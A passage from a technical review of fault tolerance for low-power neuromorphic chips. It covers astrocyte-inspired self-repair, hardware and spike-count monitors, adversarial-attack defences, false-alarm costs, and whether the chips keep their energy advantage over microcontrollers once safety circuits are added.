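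Small chips have less need for this speed. Copying Xylo's recurrent weights four bytes at a time would take 7,936 cycles, or 1.3 milliseconds at 6.25 MHz, which is negligible compared with the watchdog resets described earlier. Reading data remotely also uses energy for as long as the device runs. A rescue core that updates 1,000 neurons at every time step must read and write back 4 bytes of state for each one, or about 8 KB per step. After four steps, it has moved as much data as it would by copying all the weights once. A milliwatt chip with free memory should therefore copy the weights.

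Small chips are also less likely to have a broken core. Cao and colleagues calculate that if each core has a 0.1% chance of failing, a chip with 4,096 cores has a 98% chance of at least one failure. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of Pulsar's twelve digital spiking cores fails is 1.2%. If a chip has only one spiking core, no other can take over when it fails.

### Repair modelled on astrocytes

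Other researchers copy the way the brain itself may compensate for damage. Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that surround the connections between neurons and adjust how readily they transmit. A common model gives the probability of transmission as

$$PR(t) = PR(0)\left(1 + \frac{DSE(t) + eSP(t)}{100}\right)$$

where $DSE$ is a fast signal that is zero or negative and $eSP$ is a slower positive one. The more the receiving neuron fires, the more negative $DSE$ becomes. If some of its connections fail and it fires less, $DSE$ moves back towards zero, so the surviving connections transmit more often and partly restore the firing rate. The mechanism doesn't need to know which connection failed.

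*A Design Methodology for Fault-Tolerant Computing using Astrocyte Neural Networks* (Isik, Paul and colleagues, 2022) describes an FPGA implementation of this circuit. It took about 50% less area and 60% less power than replicating the network. Accuracy didn't drop when 10% of the network's parameters were wrong, but it fell by 23% with 20% wrong and by 54% with half wrong. Restoring full accuracy in those two cases took 28% and 49% more area.

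Comparison with replication favors the astrocyte, which is much more complex than the neurons it supports. One astrocyte used 2,368 flip-flops, while a core of 336 neurons used 129 and kept most of its data in memory blocks. The astrocyte drew 0.538 watts and the core 4.64 watts. If the same power ratio held on a custom chip, one astrocyte would add 12% to the power of its core. An astrocyte also can't silence a saturated neuron by adjusting its inputs, because the neuron fires regardless of them.

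Newer work replaces the biological circuit with a learning rule. *Astromorphic Self-Repair of Neuromorphic Hardware Systems* (2022) derives a rule from astrocyte behaviour to correct weights that drift in memristors, devices that store a weight as electrical resistance. In *STAR*, Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026) record each hidden neuron's typical activity for each class while the network is healthy, then retrain the surviving weights after a fault to restore that activity. In simulation, this improved recovery by up to nearly 60% over ordinary retraining, again without locating the faults.

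The main *STAR* experiments used non-spiking networks. The method needs labelled examples and a chip that can learn, but it needs little memory. One-byte targets would take 512 bytes on a chip with 256 hidden neurons and two classes.

### Learning under a neutron beam

Ordinary learning may also repair damage. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* tested ODIN on an FPGA in a neutron beam while it classified handwritten digits. In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near its initial 82% whether learning was on or off. Learning was on in all six four-hour runs, and accuracy dropped abruptly in two of them.

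The stable short runs are weaker evidence of tolerance than they appear. With learning off, the beam flipped 492 bits in about seven hours, but the network used only 3.9% of the weight memory. The team estimated that a flip hit a weight in use about once every 20 minutes, so each short run added only about one such error. The abrupt drops may have come from faults outside the weight memory, which learning can't be expected to repair.

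The evidence that learning helps comes from simulations that used the measured error rate. The team added errors in batches and let the network learn after each one. With batches equivalent to 20 hours in the beam, learning made little difference. With 120-hour batches, the learning network tended to stabilise later on and could stay more accurate than the fixed one. However, 120 hours in the beam produces over 8,000 flips, which would take more than ten million years to accumulate at ground level, so these results are relevant to severe radiation rather than to wearables.

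Adding learning to ODIN took 21% more lookup tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, and 11% more flip-flops. It needed no more memory, while triplication raised the memory from 36 to 108 KB. The paper concludes that learning could replace triplication, but ECC on 32-bit words would need only about 44 KB in total and would restore a flipped bit exactly. Learning is useful as extra protection on a chip that already has it, but protection alone is a poor reason to add it.

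### Selective protection compared with triplication

Full triplication adds at least 200% to the area of whatever it protects. Selective designs protect the few parts whose failure does the most harm and use tests or weaker protection elsewhere. *Safe-NEureka*, the satellite accelerator with switchable duplication, triplicates only its small controller and puts ECC on its memory interface. In a 12 nm layout, these measures added 15% to the area and reduced faulty runs by 96% in redundancy mode. With redundancy off, energy efficiency is still 11% lower than in the unprotected design.

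| Protection | Added hardware | What it achieves | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full triplication | At least 200% of area | Outvotes any one faulty copy | General estimate |
| *Safe-NEureka* | 15% of accelerator area | 96% fewer faulty runs | 12 nm layout, 2026 |
| Putra and colleagues | 36.5% of engine area | Works around known faults | 65 nm synthesis, 2023 |
| Peltekis and colleagues | 3% of array area | Detects about 94% of stuck-at faults | 28 nm synthesis, 2025 |
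| Spyrou and colleagues, online test | About 9% of a neuron | Switches off saturated neurons | Rough count from a 2021 design |
| Cao and colleagues | 4 bytes per neuron | Replaces a failed core's computation | Simulation, 2026 |

Triplication would add two cores, or 0.9 mm², to a chip like ReckOn, compared with the roughly 0.05 mm² estimated earlier for ECC. The ratio is similar for power. Two more copies of Xylo Audio 2's array would add 582 microwatts of dynamic power, or 115% of the 507 microwatts the chip uses in continuous operation, plus leakage. ECC would add roughly 32 microwatts, and running a known test pattern every ten seconds would add 0.66 microwatts, for a total of about 6% of the chip's power.

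This saving means that a fault can interrupt operation. Triplication outvotes a broken circuit immediately, but with a test every ten seconds, the network can give wrong answers for up to ten seconds. When a test fails, a single-core chip has to enter its safe state or hand over to a fallback controller. A spare update circuit that stays off until then would let the chip continue. If the spare took 10,000 GE, it would add about 1% to ReckOn's core area and, while switched off, almost nothing to the chip's power consumption.

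## Monitors that watch inputs, spikes and outputs

Self-tests find broken circuits, but a network can also go wrong when the chip's circuits work, for example because dust clogs a microphone or an electrode shifts on the skin. A monitor checks the network's inputs, spikes or outputs for signs of these problems while the device runs. The simplest monitors take a few hundred gate equivalents (GE) and almost no energy, but one that uses a model to predict normal spiking can need 150 times as much memory as Xylo has.

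### Output limits

An output limit rejects results that can't be right, such as a steering angle beyond what the wheels allow. For a 16-bit output, the comparators and the registers that hold the minimum and maximum take roughly 300 GE, or 0.03% of ReckOn's core at the density assumed earlier. If the circuit also stores the previous output, it can reject sudden jumps, such as a swing from full left to full right within one control period.

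Most of a classifier's wrong answers are within its output limits, because a keyword spotter that confuses two words still reports a valid word. Limiting how often each answer may occur catches some of these faults, since a seizure detector that reports fifty seizures in an hour is probably broken. But the number of outputs can look normal even when most of them are wrong. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking object detector and cut its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, yet it still reported over 70% as many objects as before.

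### Spike counters with thresholds

Counting spikes inside the network can expose a fault before it reaches the output. One counter can add up the spikes from the whole array over a fixed period, and two comparators check the total against lower and upper thresholds. A 24-bit version, which has room for the 31 spikes that each Xylo neuron can send in one time step, takes roughly 700 GE, compared with 540 GE for one neuron.

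*Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (Baik, Parsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network whose total spike count reveals a fault in a power converter, a circuit that changes one supply voltage into another. The network receives 1.5-millisecond recordings of the converter's current and voltage and estimates three component values, including the series resistance. Its neurons keep their membrane potentials from one recording to the next, so their activity settles as long as the converter stays the same.

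With a healthy converter, the hidden neurons produced 6.3% of their maximum possible spikes. When the resistance tripled at the 21st of 40 recordings, the rate rose to 11.8% in that recording. A gradual rise to the same resistance increased the rate from 6.6% to 10.9%. The network has 384 hidden neurons and runs for 100 time steps per recording, so the sudden fault raised the count from about 2,400 to 4,500 spikes. A 16-bit counter could register this increase and, even at a picojoule per count, would use about 0.1% of the 3.3 microjoules that Baik and colleagues project for each inference.

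That projection multiplies 333,470 operations by 9.9 picojoules per operation, a figure from a different chip made in a 40 nm process. At one recording per second, the result is 3.3 microwatts. Such estimates leave out static power and the energy of moving spikes, according to *Neuromorphic Object Detection* (2026). The omission matters here because Xylo Audio 2 draws 216 microwatts when idle, 65 times the projection.

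The fault tests changed the resistance but not the converter's load. In a real device, switching on a motor might also raise the spike rate. The study gives no false-alarm rate to use in choosing a threshold.

Separate counters for each neuron can show where the activity changed. *Dynamic Reliability Management in Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) uses 16-bit counters to decide when to rest overused circuits, and calculates that 12 groups of 128 neurons need 24 kilobits, or 3 KB. Counters of the same size for Xylo's 1,000 hidden neurons would take 2 KB, or 1.6% of its 124 KB memory. Storing a lower and an upper threshold for each neuron would add 4 KB. Reading and rewriting a neuron's counter at each spike would use 20 picojoules, at the 10 picojoules per memory access assumed earlier.

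### Small classifiers on spike counts

A fault can shift many counts slightly without pushing any of them past its threshold. A small classifier can add up these shifts:

$$d = \sum_j \frac{(n_j - m_j)^2}{s_j^2}$$

Here $n_j$ is the current count from counter $j$, $m_j$ is its usual value and $s_j$ is its usual spread. The monitor raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a limit. It is a one-class classifier, so engineers can set it up with only examples of normal operation.

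Different keywords produce different spikes, so what counts as normal depends on the input. Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore compared each new pattern of spike counts with a typical pattern for each class. With 1,000 neurons, ten classes and one byte per value, the typical patterns would take 10 KB, or 8% of Xylo's memory, whereas storing the patterns from 10,000 training examples would take 10 MB. *MorphSNN* (2026) makes the same memory saving with patterns based on which connections an input activates, and reports that its accuracy matches that of a method that stores the whole training set.

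#### Two classifiers and a replay

*On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) describes an early on-chip monitor of this type, which ran on an FPGA. Two classifiers use spike counts to predict whether the network will answer correctly. They look for both hardware faults and unusual inputs. If their confidence is low, the chip replays the input and checks again.

This method uses one counter for each feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Stratigopoulos's *Reliability of Spiking Neural Network VLSI Implementations* shows an accelerator with 22 feature maps in its convolutional layers, so it would need 22 counters instead of one for each of its thousands of neurons. Engineers train the classifiers on spike counts from a fault-free network, according to Spyrou and colleagues.

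The test adds no delay for the vast majority of inferences, but the paper's abstract gives no figures for area or power. If both classifiers used the formula above, they would need about 220 bytes for the counts, usual values and spreads, and about 180 arithmetic operations per decision. The device also has to store the last input for a possible replay, which would take 800 bytes for an input with 16 channels, 100 time steps and four-bit spike counts.

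A chip that sorts recorded nerve signals gives a rough idea of the energy and area a spike monitor might need. *A Lightweight Architecture for Real-Time Neuronal-Spike Classification* (2023) lists 311 nanojoules and 0.081 mm² for its small neural classifier. The energy is 5% of that used by an inference on Xylo Audio 2, but the area is 18% of ReckOn's core. A simple detector uses 4.5 nanojoules and wakes the classifier only when a signal arrives. A spike monitor could similarly run a counter all the time and a classifier only when the count looks unusual.

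### Reading membrane potentials

Spike counts can miss serious sensor faults. *Vmem-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) simulated six faults in a car's event camera and compared several monitors. Each monitor's score was how often it rated a faulty frame as more abnormal than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor based on spike counts scored 0.97 for stuck-on pixels but between 0.34 and 0.52 for the other five faults.

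Their own monitor reads membrane potentials, which carry information even when a neuron doesn't fire. It calculates the average, the variance and a measure of extreme values for 704 channels, and how activity is spread across the image. On single frames at the highest severity, it scored above 0.86 for four of the six faults. It scored only 0.55 for bursts of false events, the most damaging fault, which almost completely stopped the network from finding cars and pedestrians. Averaging the results over 64 frames raised the score for bursts to 0.89. This takes 3.2 seconds, which is too long for emergency braking, but it could reveal a dirty or failing sensor.

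A reduced version of the monitor ran on five microcontroller boards. The fastest needed at most 10.8 milliseconds for each 50-millisecond frame. The slowest, which has no floating-point hardware, needed 247 milliseconds and couldn't keep up. If the fastest board draws 13.3 milliwatts, the figure used earlier for an ordinary microcontroller, it uses up to 144 microjoules per frame, or 2.9 milliwatts in continuous use. That is almost six times Pulsar's typical power. The times also exclude moving the potentials to the microcontroller. Checking one frame every 3.2 seconds would reduce the monitor's power to 45 microwatts but lose the benefit of averaging.

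### A second model of normal behaviour

A second network can check the same sensors independently. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a spiking network that looks for attacks in plant sensor data. In simulation, it detected 24 of 25 attacks within ten seconds. Each inference takes 42,433 operations, or about one microjoule at a projected 23 picojoules per operation. Running this network once for every inference on Xylo Audio 2 would raise the chip's dynamic energy by 15%.

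Predicting the behaviour of individual neurons takes far more memory. In *Online Performance Monitoring of Neuromorphic Computing Systems*, Mishra, Das and Kandasamy (2023) simulated a grid of weights in which each row carries an input and each column feeds a neuron. For each column, a model uses the input spikes to predict the average interval between the neuron's output spikes. If the measured interval differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the monitor reports a fault.

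Every row and column needs its own measuring circuit, with five registers for the time, the intervals and the number of spikes. At 16 bits each, the registers take about 480 gate equivalents (GE), nearly the area of a 540-GE neuron. A grid of 128 by 128 weights needs 256 such circuits, and their registers alone would take up 14% of ReckOn's core area. The smallest set of models for 128 columns takes 19 MB, which a milliwatt chip would have to store in external memory.

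Detection was also poor on large grids. With half the weights in use, the monitor detected 72% of missing-spike faults on a grid of 32 by 32 but only 16% on one of 128 by 128. Part of the reason may be the measure itself. For $k$ spikes at times $t_1$ to $t_k$, the average interval is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=2}^{k}(t_i - t_{i-1}) = \frac{t_k - t_1}{k-1}$$

The times of the spikes between the first and last cancel out when the intervals are averaged, so a fault that only delays those spikes doesn't change the average. A smaller circuit could therefore store only the first time, the last time and the number of spikes.

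*Hierarchical Model-Based Approach for Concurrent Testing of Neuromorphic Architecture* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) later combined predictions for the whole system with predictions for individual neurons. It reports high fault coverage with less computation in tests on an open-source processor design.

The table compares the monitors using the rough counts above. It leaves out the membrane-potential monitor, which needs no spike counters.

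| Monitor | Spike counters | Memory | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits | None | 4 bytes | 2 comparisons per output |
| Counter for the whole array | 1 | 9 bytes | 1 addition per active neuron and time step, 2 comparisons per period |
| Counter for each of 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 6 KB with thresholds | 1 addition per spike, 2,000 comparisons per period |
| Two classifiers on 22 feature maps | 22 | 220 bytes, plus the stored input | About 180 operations per decision |
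| Typical patterns for ten classes | 1,000 | 12 KB | About 10,000 subtractions per decision |
| Predicted intervals for 128 neurons | 256 circuits | 19 MB | 128 predictions per second |

### A defence that reduced energy use

An attacker who wants to hide a fault can try to fool the monitor. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, measured the energy needed to resist such attacks. The tested network uses camera and motion-sensor data to check the health of a simulated lunar rover. An attack succeeds if the network classifies an anomaly as normal.

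The tests used BrainChip's AKD1000, a 28 nm chip with 80 processing units, running at 300 MHz. Kaczmarek added three defences one after another and averaged ten runs of each of the four configurations. When converting sensor readings into spikes, the first defence keeps probabilities for several possible spike patterns, so a small timing shift changes the probabilities only slightly. The second raises a neuron's threshold after each spike and then lets it fall back, which suppresses rapid bursts. The third tracks how much each weight's recent updates vary and slows learning for the most volatile weights. Unlike a hardware lock, it lets the other weights keep learning at the normal rate.

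| Configuration | Energy per inference | Relative spike activity | Successful gradient attacks | Successful timing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 µJ | 1.00 | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| New input encoding | 51.4 µJ | 1.08 | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Adaptive thresholds added | 49.8 µJ | 1.02 | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| Gated learning added | 45.1 µJ | 0.94 | 18.7% | 25.1% |

Gradient attacks use the network's gradients to find the most damaging change to the input, and timing attacks shift spikes by up to three milliseconds. Running the network with the full defence used 6.4% less energy than running it with no defence. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, and each inference took 1.2 milliseconds instead of 1.1. Under stronger gradient attacks, the attack success rate rose to 35.4% with the defence, compared with 93.5% without it.

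Energy fell because the event-driven chip had fewer spikes to process. The new encoding produced more spikes, but the other two defences removed more than it added. Kaczmarek attributes the final drop to the suppressed weight updates. On a processor that does the same calculations regardless of spikes, the defences would probably save little or nothing.

The saving is larger than the variation between runs, but it probably applies only to dynamic energy. A straight line through the four results gives about 2.5 microjoules at zero activity, which suggests the figures include almost no idle power. If Xylo Audio 2 saved the same 6.4% of its dynamic energy, its total consumption would fall by 3.7% in continuous use and by 0.2% at one inference per second.

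A desktop computer handled part of the new encoding, which added 0.08 milliseconds, and the chip's power sensors didn't measure that computer's energy. A 13.3-milliwatt microcontroller that took fifty times as long to do the same work would use 53 microjoules, more than the chip uses for the whole inference. Kaczmarek lists the extra delay only for the second configuration, although the later ones also include the encoding.

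The chip uses 45.1 microjoules in 1.2 milliseconds during inference, or about 38 milliwatts, which is far more than Xylo or Pulsar draws. Gated learning would also need memory on a smaller chip, since storing even four bits of update history per weight would take 16 kB for 31,744 weights.

The benchmark is evidence that a defence can save energy by reducing spiking, but its sole author tested their own defence on only one chip and one task. It measures resistance to attack, so it doesn't show that watchdogs, error correction or duplicated processors would save energy.

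### Reporting to a remote overseer

A device could instead send its spike counts to a phone or server, which has room for large models. The energy of a radio message depends on the range, the protocol and how long the device waits for a reply. For example, if a radio draws 15 milliwatts for three milliseconds to send a short message and receive an acknowledgement, each message uses 45 microjoules.

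| Arrangement | Average added power |
|---|---|
| Classify every inference on the chip | 14 µW |
| Send a message after every inference | 2,000 µW |
| Send one message a second | 45 µW |
| Send one message a minute | 0.75 µW |

The first row uses the 311-nanojoule classifier and the 22.7 milliseconds that Xylo Audio 2 takes per inference. One radio message uses as much energy as about 145 of these classifications. Remote checking therefore saves energy only if the device combines at least 145 results in each message, which means waiting 3.3 seconds or more between reports. That delay may be acceptable for tracking a slowly ageing sensor, but not for stopping a robot.

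Larger reports take more energy to send. Sending two 16-bit values for each of the 256 rows and columns in the grid that Mishra and colleagues simulated would take about eight more milliseconds at one megabit per second. Sending one such report every second would use about 170 microwatts on average, a third of what Xylo Audio 2 draws in continuous use.

A remote overseer also can't tell a failed device from a lost connection, so the device still needs a local way to reach its safe state. The radio is best used for sending an occasional summary and any alarm the device has already acted on.

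### What false alarms cost

Every alarm on a healthy device uses energy for an unnecessary response. If a monitor checks one window every $T$ seconds, false alarms add an average power of

$$P = \frac{f\,e_a}{T}$$

where $f$ is the share of healthy windows that trigger an alarm and $e_a$ is the energy of the response. The next table applies this to three settings of the full monitor that Rana and colleagues tested, with 3.2-second windows. The detection rates are for the most severe version of each fault. The responses are a replay on Xylo Audio 2, a replay of a full three-second HyVox window, and a fallback microcontroller that runs for one second at 13.3 milliwatts.

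| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Timing faults detected | Blocked views detected | Xylo Audio 2 replay | HyVox replay | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 3,940 | 71% | 100% | 0.3 µW | 74 µW | 607 µW |
| 2.8% | 760 | 55% | 100% | 0.06 µW | 14 µW | 116 µW |
| 0.5% | 135 | 39% | 0.8% | 0.01 µW | 2.5 µW | 21 µW |

Short replays use almost no energy even at the most sensitive setting, whereas the fallback could more than double the power of Xylo Audio 2. Reducing false alarms to 0.5% saves most of that energy, but the monitor then misses nearly every blocked view. At the middle setting, the fallback would still take over about once every two minutes, which would make most robots unusable regardless of energy use.

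A replay can reveal a brief hardware error, much as running a calculation twice on one processor can. It can't rule out every false alarm, because an unusual but harmless sound will trigger the alarm both times. The device needs new data to resolve such a case.

Requiring alarms in two consecutive windows would mean waiting 6.4 seconds, but it would reduce the 760 false alarms a day to about 21 if the windows were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because an unusual scene such as a long tunnel can last for many windows.

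## Whether the efficiency advantage survives

Most of the protections described so far draw too little power to cancel a neuromorphic chip's energy advantage over an ordinary microcontroller. In the most detailed published comparison, the neuromorphic system could draw more than 4 extra milliwatts and still use less energy than the microcontroller. Idle power matters more. Even without safety circuits, the same system uses more energy than the microcontroller if it makes decisions less often than about once every nine seconds.

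### Two measured comparisons

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) compared Xylo Audio 2 with an Arduino Nano 33 BLE, a small board with a common type of microcontroller. Both classified one-second sound clips as coming from an airport, a street, a bus or a park, and both were right about 80% of the time. Each inference used 0.028 millijoules of dynamic energy on Xylo and 0.934 millijoules on the Arduino, 33.4 times as much. Some of the paper's authors work at SynSense, which makes Xylo.

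That ratio leaves out the step that turns sound into input for the network. The Arduino does this in software, which uses another 0.917 millijoules, while Xylo has an analog circuit that uses 0.015 millijoules per second of sound. Including this step raises the ratio to 43.

It also leaves out idle power, which the team measured for the whole Arduino board (79.4 milliwatts) but, for Xylo, only for the chip (0.351 milliwatts). Adding these figures would give Xylo a roughly 200-fold lead, nearly all of it due to the board. A fairer estimate replaces the board's idle power with 0.05 milliwatts, the figure for a low-power microcontroller. At one inference a second, Xylo would then use about 0.39 millijoules per inference and the microcontroller about 1.9, or 4.8 times as much.

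In the HyVox study (November 2026), Addy and colleagues compared Xylo Audio 3 and its host with four ordinary networks on an STM32U575 microcontroller. Both devices ran at 50 MHz. The table shows HyVox and the three networks that recognised speakers more accurately than it did. It omits the fourth, which was less accurate and used the most energy.

| Network | Time per window | Dynamic energy | Total energy | Correct speaker among 20 | Rejection error |
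|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyVox | 0.96 s | 1.63 mJ | 3.8 mJ | 94.9% | 13.2% |
| BC-ResNet-1 | 1.66 s | 22.01 mJ | 22.1 mJ | 97.6% | 7.7% |
| DS-CNN-S | 2.02 s | 27.06 mJ | 27.2 mJ | 99.3% | 4.1% |
| Small-footprint network | 2.15 s | 28.63 mJ | 28.7 mJ | 99.6% | 2.4% |

BC-ResNet-1, the most efficient of the ordinary networks, used 13.5 times as much dynamic energy as HyVox but only 5.8 times as much total energy. HyVox's advantage shrinks because it draws 2.30 milliwatts when idle, while the microcontroller draws only 0.05.

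HyVox also makes more mistakes than BC-ResNet-1. Its rejection error is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects household members. With 20 members, this is 13.2% for HyVox and 7.7% for BC-ResNet-1. With two members, it is 5.5% and 2.8%. An ordinary network small enough to make as many mistakes as HyVox would probably use less than 22 millijoules, so part of the 13.5-fold lead comes from HyVox's lower accuracy. Addy and colleagues say that a security-critical product would need a lower error rate or a second factor, such as a PIN, but their energy figures don't include a second factor.

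### The idle-power gap

*Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* uses the same chip as HyVox. Its idle figure of under 0.1 milliwatts, quoted earlier, is lower partly because it excludes the host and partly because the core ran at 6.25 MHz, an eighth of the speed in HyVox.

HyVox couldn't keep up at the lower speed. If its processing time grew in proportion, each three-second window would take 7.7 seconds to process. It needs at least 16 MHz. At that speed, idle power would fall to about 0.74 milliwatts if all of it scaled with clock speed, though leakage and the host's power draw would keep it somewhat higher.

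The chip could instead run at 50 MHz while it processes a window and slow down afterwards. If it idled at 0.1 milliwatts between windows and its sleeping host drew another 0.05, the system would use about 4.1 millijoules per decision at one decision every three seconds. It would use 8.5 millijoules if it idled at 2.30 milliwatts throughout. Nobody has published a measurement of HyVox running this way.

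### Against better conventional hardware

A spiking network saves energy mainly when silent neurons let it skip memory accesses. As Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sustainable AI*, fetching data from memory takes more energy than arithmetic on specialised hardware. To process one connection, an ordinary network reads an input, a weight and a partial sum, then writes the new sum back. The energy advantage is usually attributed to arithmetic, because a spiking network adds where an ordinary network multiplies and adds. Fono, Singh and colleagues consider this a poor guide to energy, both because of the memory accesses and because the number of additions depends on how often the neurons fire.

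*All in One Timestep* (Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond, 2025) cites an estimate that arithmetic takes only 1% of the energy in a large spiking image classifier. If that held for a small chip, a second adder to check the first would use very little extra energy, while error-correcting memory would use much more.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, calculated when spiking beats an equivalent ordinary network. They paired each spiking network with a quantized one, meaning an ordinary network that stores its values in a few bits. The pair share the same structure and the same weights. If the spiking network runs for $T$ time steps, a neuron can fire between 0 and $T$ times, so its partner needs

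$$b = \lceil \log_2 (T+1) \rceil$$

bits to represent the same range of values. For five time steps, that is three bits.

In their model, sending a spike to a neighbouring core in its own packet takes 3 picojoules, while an ordinary network can send its values in a steady stream at 0.25 picojoules per bit. If neurons fire in 5.7% of time steps, each input produces an average of 0.285 spikes over five steps, which take 0.86 picojoules to send. The ordinary network sends three bits per input, which takes 0.75 picojoules. The spiking network makes up the difference by fetching a weight only when a spike arrives.

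That firing rate is the break-even point for a network with 4,096 inputs per neuron and four-bit weights. Above it, the ordinary network uses less energy. Raising or lowering the assumed energy needed to move data by half shifts the break-even point to between 3.4% and 10.8%. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend spiking networks only for up to five time steps and firing rates below about 5.7%.

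Few of the tested networks met these conditions. In 12 pairs of image classifiers trained with three to eight time steps, the spiking network used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart in only one pair, by 1.3%. Assuming that a spike takes no more energy to send than an ordinary bit, the spiking network used less energy in all 12. When each neuron could fire at most once, with the timing carrying the value, it used less in seven of the 12.

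These thresholds don't transfer directly to Xylo. It has one core, so its spikes don't cross a network between cores, and its neurons can send up to 31 spikes in one time step. Castagnetti and colleagues estimated that an image classifier built from neurons with such multi-level spikes needs a single time step and a third of the energy of an equivalent ordinary network. Their estimate is also a calculation, though it includes memory accesses.

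HyVox runs for 293 time steps per window, far above the limit of five, but uses much less energy than a microcontroller. One reason is that sound arrives over time, so an ordinary network also has to process many short slices of it. Another is that Yan and colleagues compared two specialised chips, while Addy and colleagues compared a specialised chip with a general-purpose one, which uses energy to fetch and decode instructions. Some of HyVox's advantage therefore probably comes from specialisation, and a small accelerator for quantized networks might achieve that part without spikes.

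A more efficient microcontroller could also eliminate the advantage. BC-ResNet-1 takes about 83 million clock cycles per window, and the 22 nm research microcontroller that Bauer and colleagues measured uses 4.8 picojoules per cycle. If that microcontroller had enough memory and needed the same number of cycles, it would use 0.4 millijoules per window, a quarter of HyVox's dynamic energy. HyVox's advantage is therefore over microcontrollers that engineers can easily buy, not over conventional computing in general.

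The brain-stimulation study shows how much depends on the choice of opponent. Its Xylo controller used 164 microjoules per inference, and an ordinary network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano used 28.1 times as much. But the Jetson is a small computer that draws over 5 watts. The ordinary network needs only about 28,000 multiplications, so at four clock cycles each, a 13.3-milliwatt microcontroller would use about 30 microjoules, less than a fifth of Xylo's energy. (That particular network failed to control the symptoms, so it couldn't have replaced the spiking one.)

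### Adding safety circuits to HyVox

Suppose HyVox and the microcontroller both stay powered between decisions. With $t$ in seconds, their energies per decision in millijoules are

$$E_{HyVox} = 2.30\,t + 1.63, \qquad E_{MCU} = 0.05\,t + 22.01$$

where the microcontroller runs BC-ResNet-1. The two are equal when $t = 20.38/2.25$, or about nine seconds.

| Time between decisions | HyVox | Microcontroller | Microcontroller relative to HyVox |
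|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 8.53 mJ | 22.16 mJ | 2.6 |
| 5 s | 13.1 mJ | 22.3 mJ | 1.7 |
| 9 s | 22.3 mJ | 22.5 mJ | 1.0 |
| 30 s | 70.6 mJ | 23.5 mJ | 0.33 |
| 60 s | 139.6 mJ | 25.0 mJ | 0.18 |

At one decision every three seconds, idle power accounts for 81% of HyVox's energy and less than 1% of the microcontroller's. These totals don't include the energy used to turn sound into input. If we borrow Yik and colleagues' measurements for that step, it would add about 2.8 millijoules to the microcontroller's total and almost nothing to HyVox's, so the microcontroller would use 2.9 times as much energy as HyVox instead of 2.6 times.

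A light package of protections might draw 12 microwatts. Based on the estimates in earlier sections, that is enough for

- an external windowed watchdog
- two one-millisecond wake-ups of the host per decision, one to refresh the watchdog and one to run a simple fallback program
- a scan of the weights every second
- a full test window every hour

About a microwatt remains for output limits and a spike counter. The package can be this small partly because HyVox never changes its weights after manufacture. The host adds a new speaker by storing a 64-byte description of their voice, so a lock can block all writes to the weight memory and one reference hash works for every device.

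The next table shows HyVox with this package and some larger protections added, at one decision every three seconds. The microcontroller has no added protection and uses 22.16 millijoules.

| Protection added to HyVox | Added energy | Total | Microcontroller relative to HyVox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light package, 12 µW | 0.04 mJ | 8.57 mJ | 2.6 |
| Light package and error-correcting weight memory | 0.22 mJ | 8.75 mJ | 2.5 |
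| 30% more of all energy | 2.56 mJ | 11.1 mJ | 2.0 |
| Fallback microcontroller, awake 10% of the time | 4.1 mJ | 12.7 mJ | 1.8 |
| Second copy of the whole system | 8.53 mJ | 17.1 mJ | 1.3 |
| Three copies of the whole system | 17.1 mJ | 25.6 mJ | 0.87 |
| Fallback microcontroller, always running | 39.9 mJ | 48.4 mJ | 0.46 |

The light package adds 0.4% to HyVox's energy use. On a battery that holds 675 milliwatt-hours, about as much as a large coin cell, HyVox would run for nearly ten days, and the package would shorten that by one hour. Even if HyVox's total energy use rose by 30%, it would still use half as much as the microcontroller.

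HyVox loses its lead when constant extra draw reaches about 4.5 milliwatts, the 13.63-millijoule energy difference divided by three seconds. Of the single circuits described earlier that would suit such a device, only a second microcontroller that never sleeps draws that much. Tripling everything also exceeds this limit.

The limit falls as decisions become less frequent. It is 1.8 milliwatts at one decision every five seconds and close to zero at one every nine seconds. The light package moves the break-even point by only 0.05 seconds, while a 30% rise in all energy moves it from nine seconds to about 6.8 seconds.

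Reducing idle power would save far more energy than trimming the protections. If HyVox slowed its clock between windows as described above, it would save 4.4 millijoules per decision, over 100 times what the light package uses. The microcontroller would then use 5.3 times as much energy as HyVox at three seconds, and the break-even point would rise to about three minutes. Even three copies of HyVox would use less energy than one unprotected microcontroller.

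### If the microcontroller needs protection too

Comparing a protected neuromorphic chip with an unprotected microcontroller is unfair, because a microcontroller can also hang, lose a bit or load tampered weights. A safety-critical product would need a watchdog and memory checks with either processor. Many microcontrollers already have a watchdog, and some have error-correcting memory, whose draw is already included in their measured power. On this view, only the difference between the two safety overheads should count against the neuromorphic chip.

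For HyVox that difference is small. The host needs its watchdog, refresh and fallback program in either design. In the light package, only the weight scan, hourly test and spike counter are there solely to protect the spiking array, and together they draw about 3 microwatts. Error-correcting weight memory would add about 60 microwatts on average if Xylo Audio 3 spends half its dynamic energy reading weights, as assumed earlier for Xylo Audio 2. Together, these protections would use 2.2% of HyVox's energy.

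Some protections even increase the lead when both devices use them.

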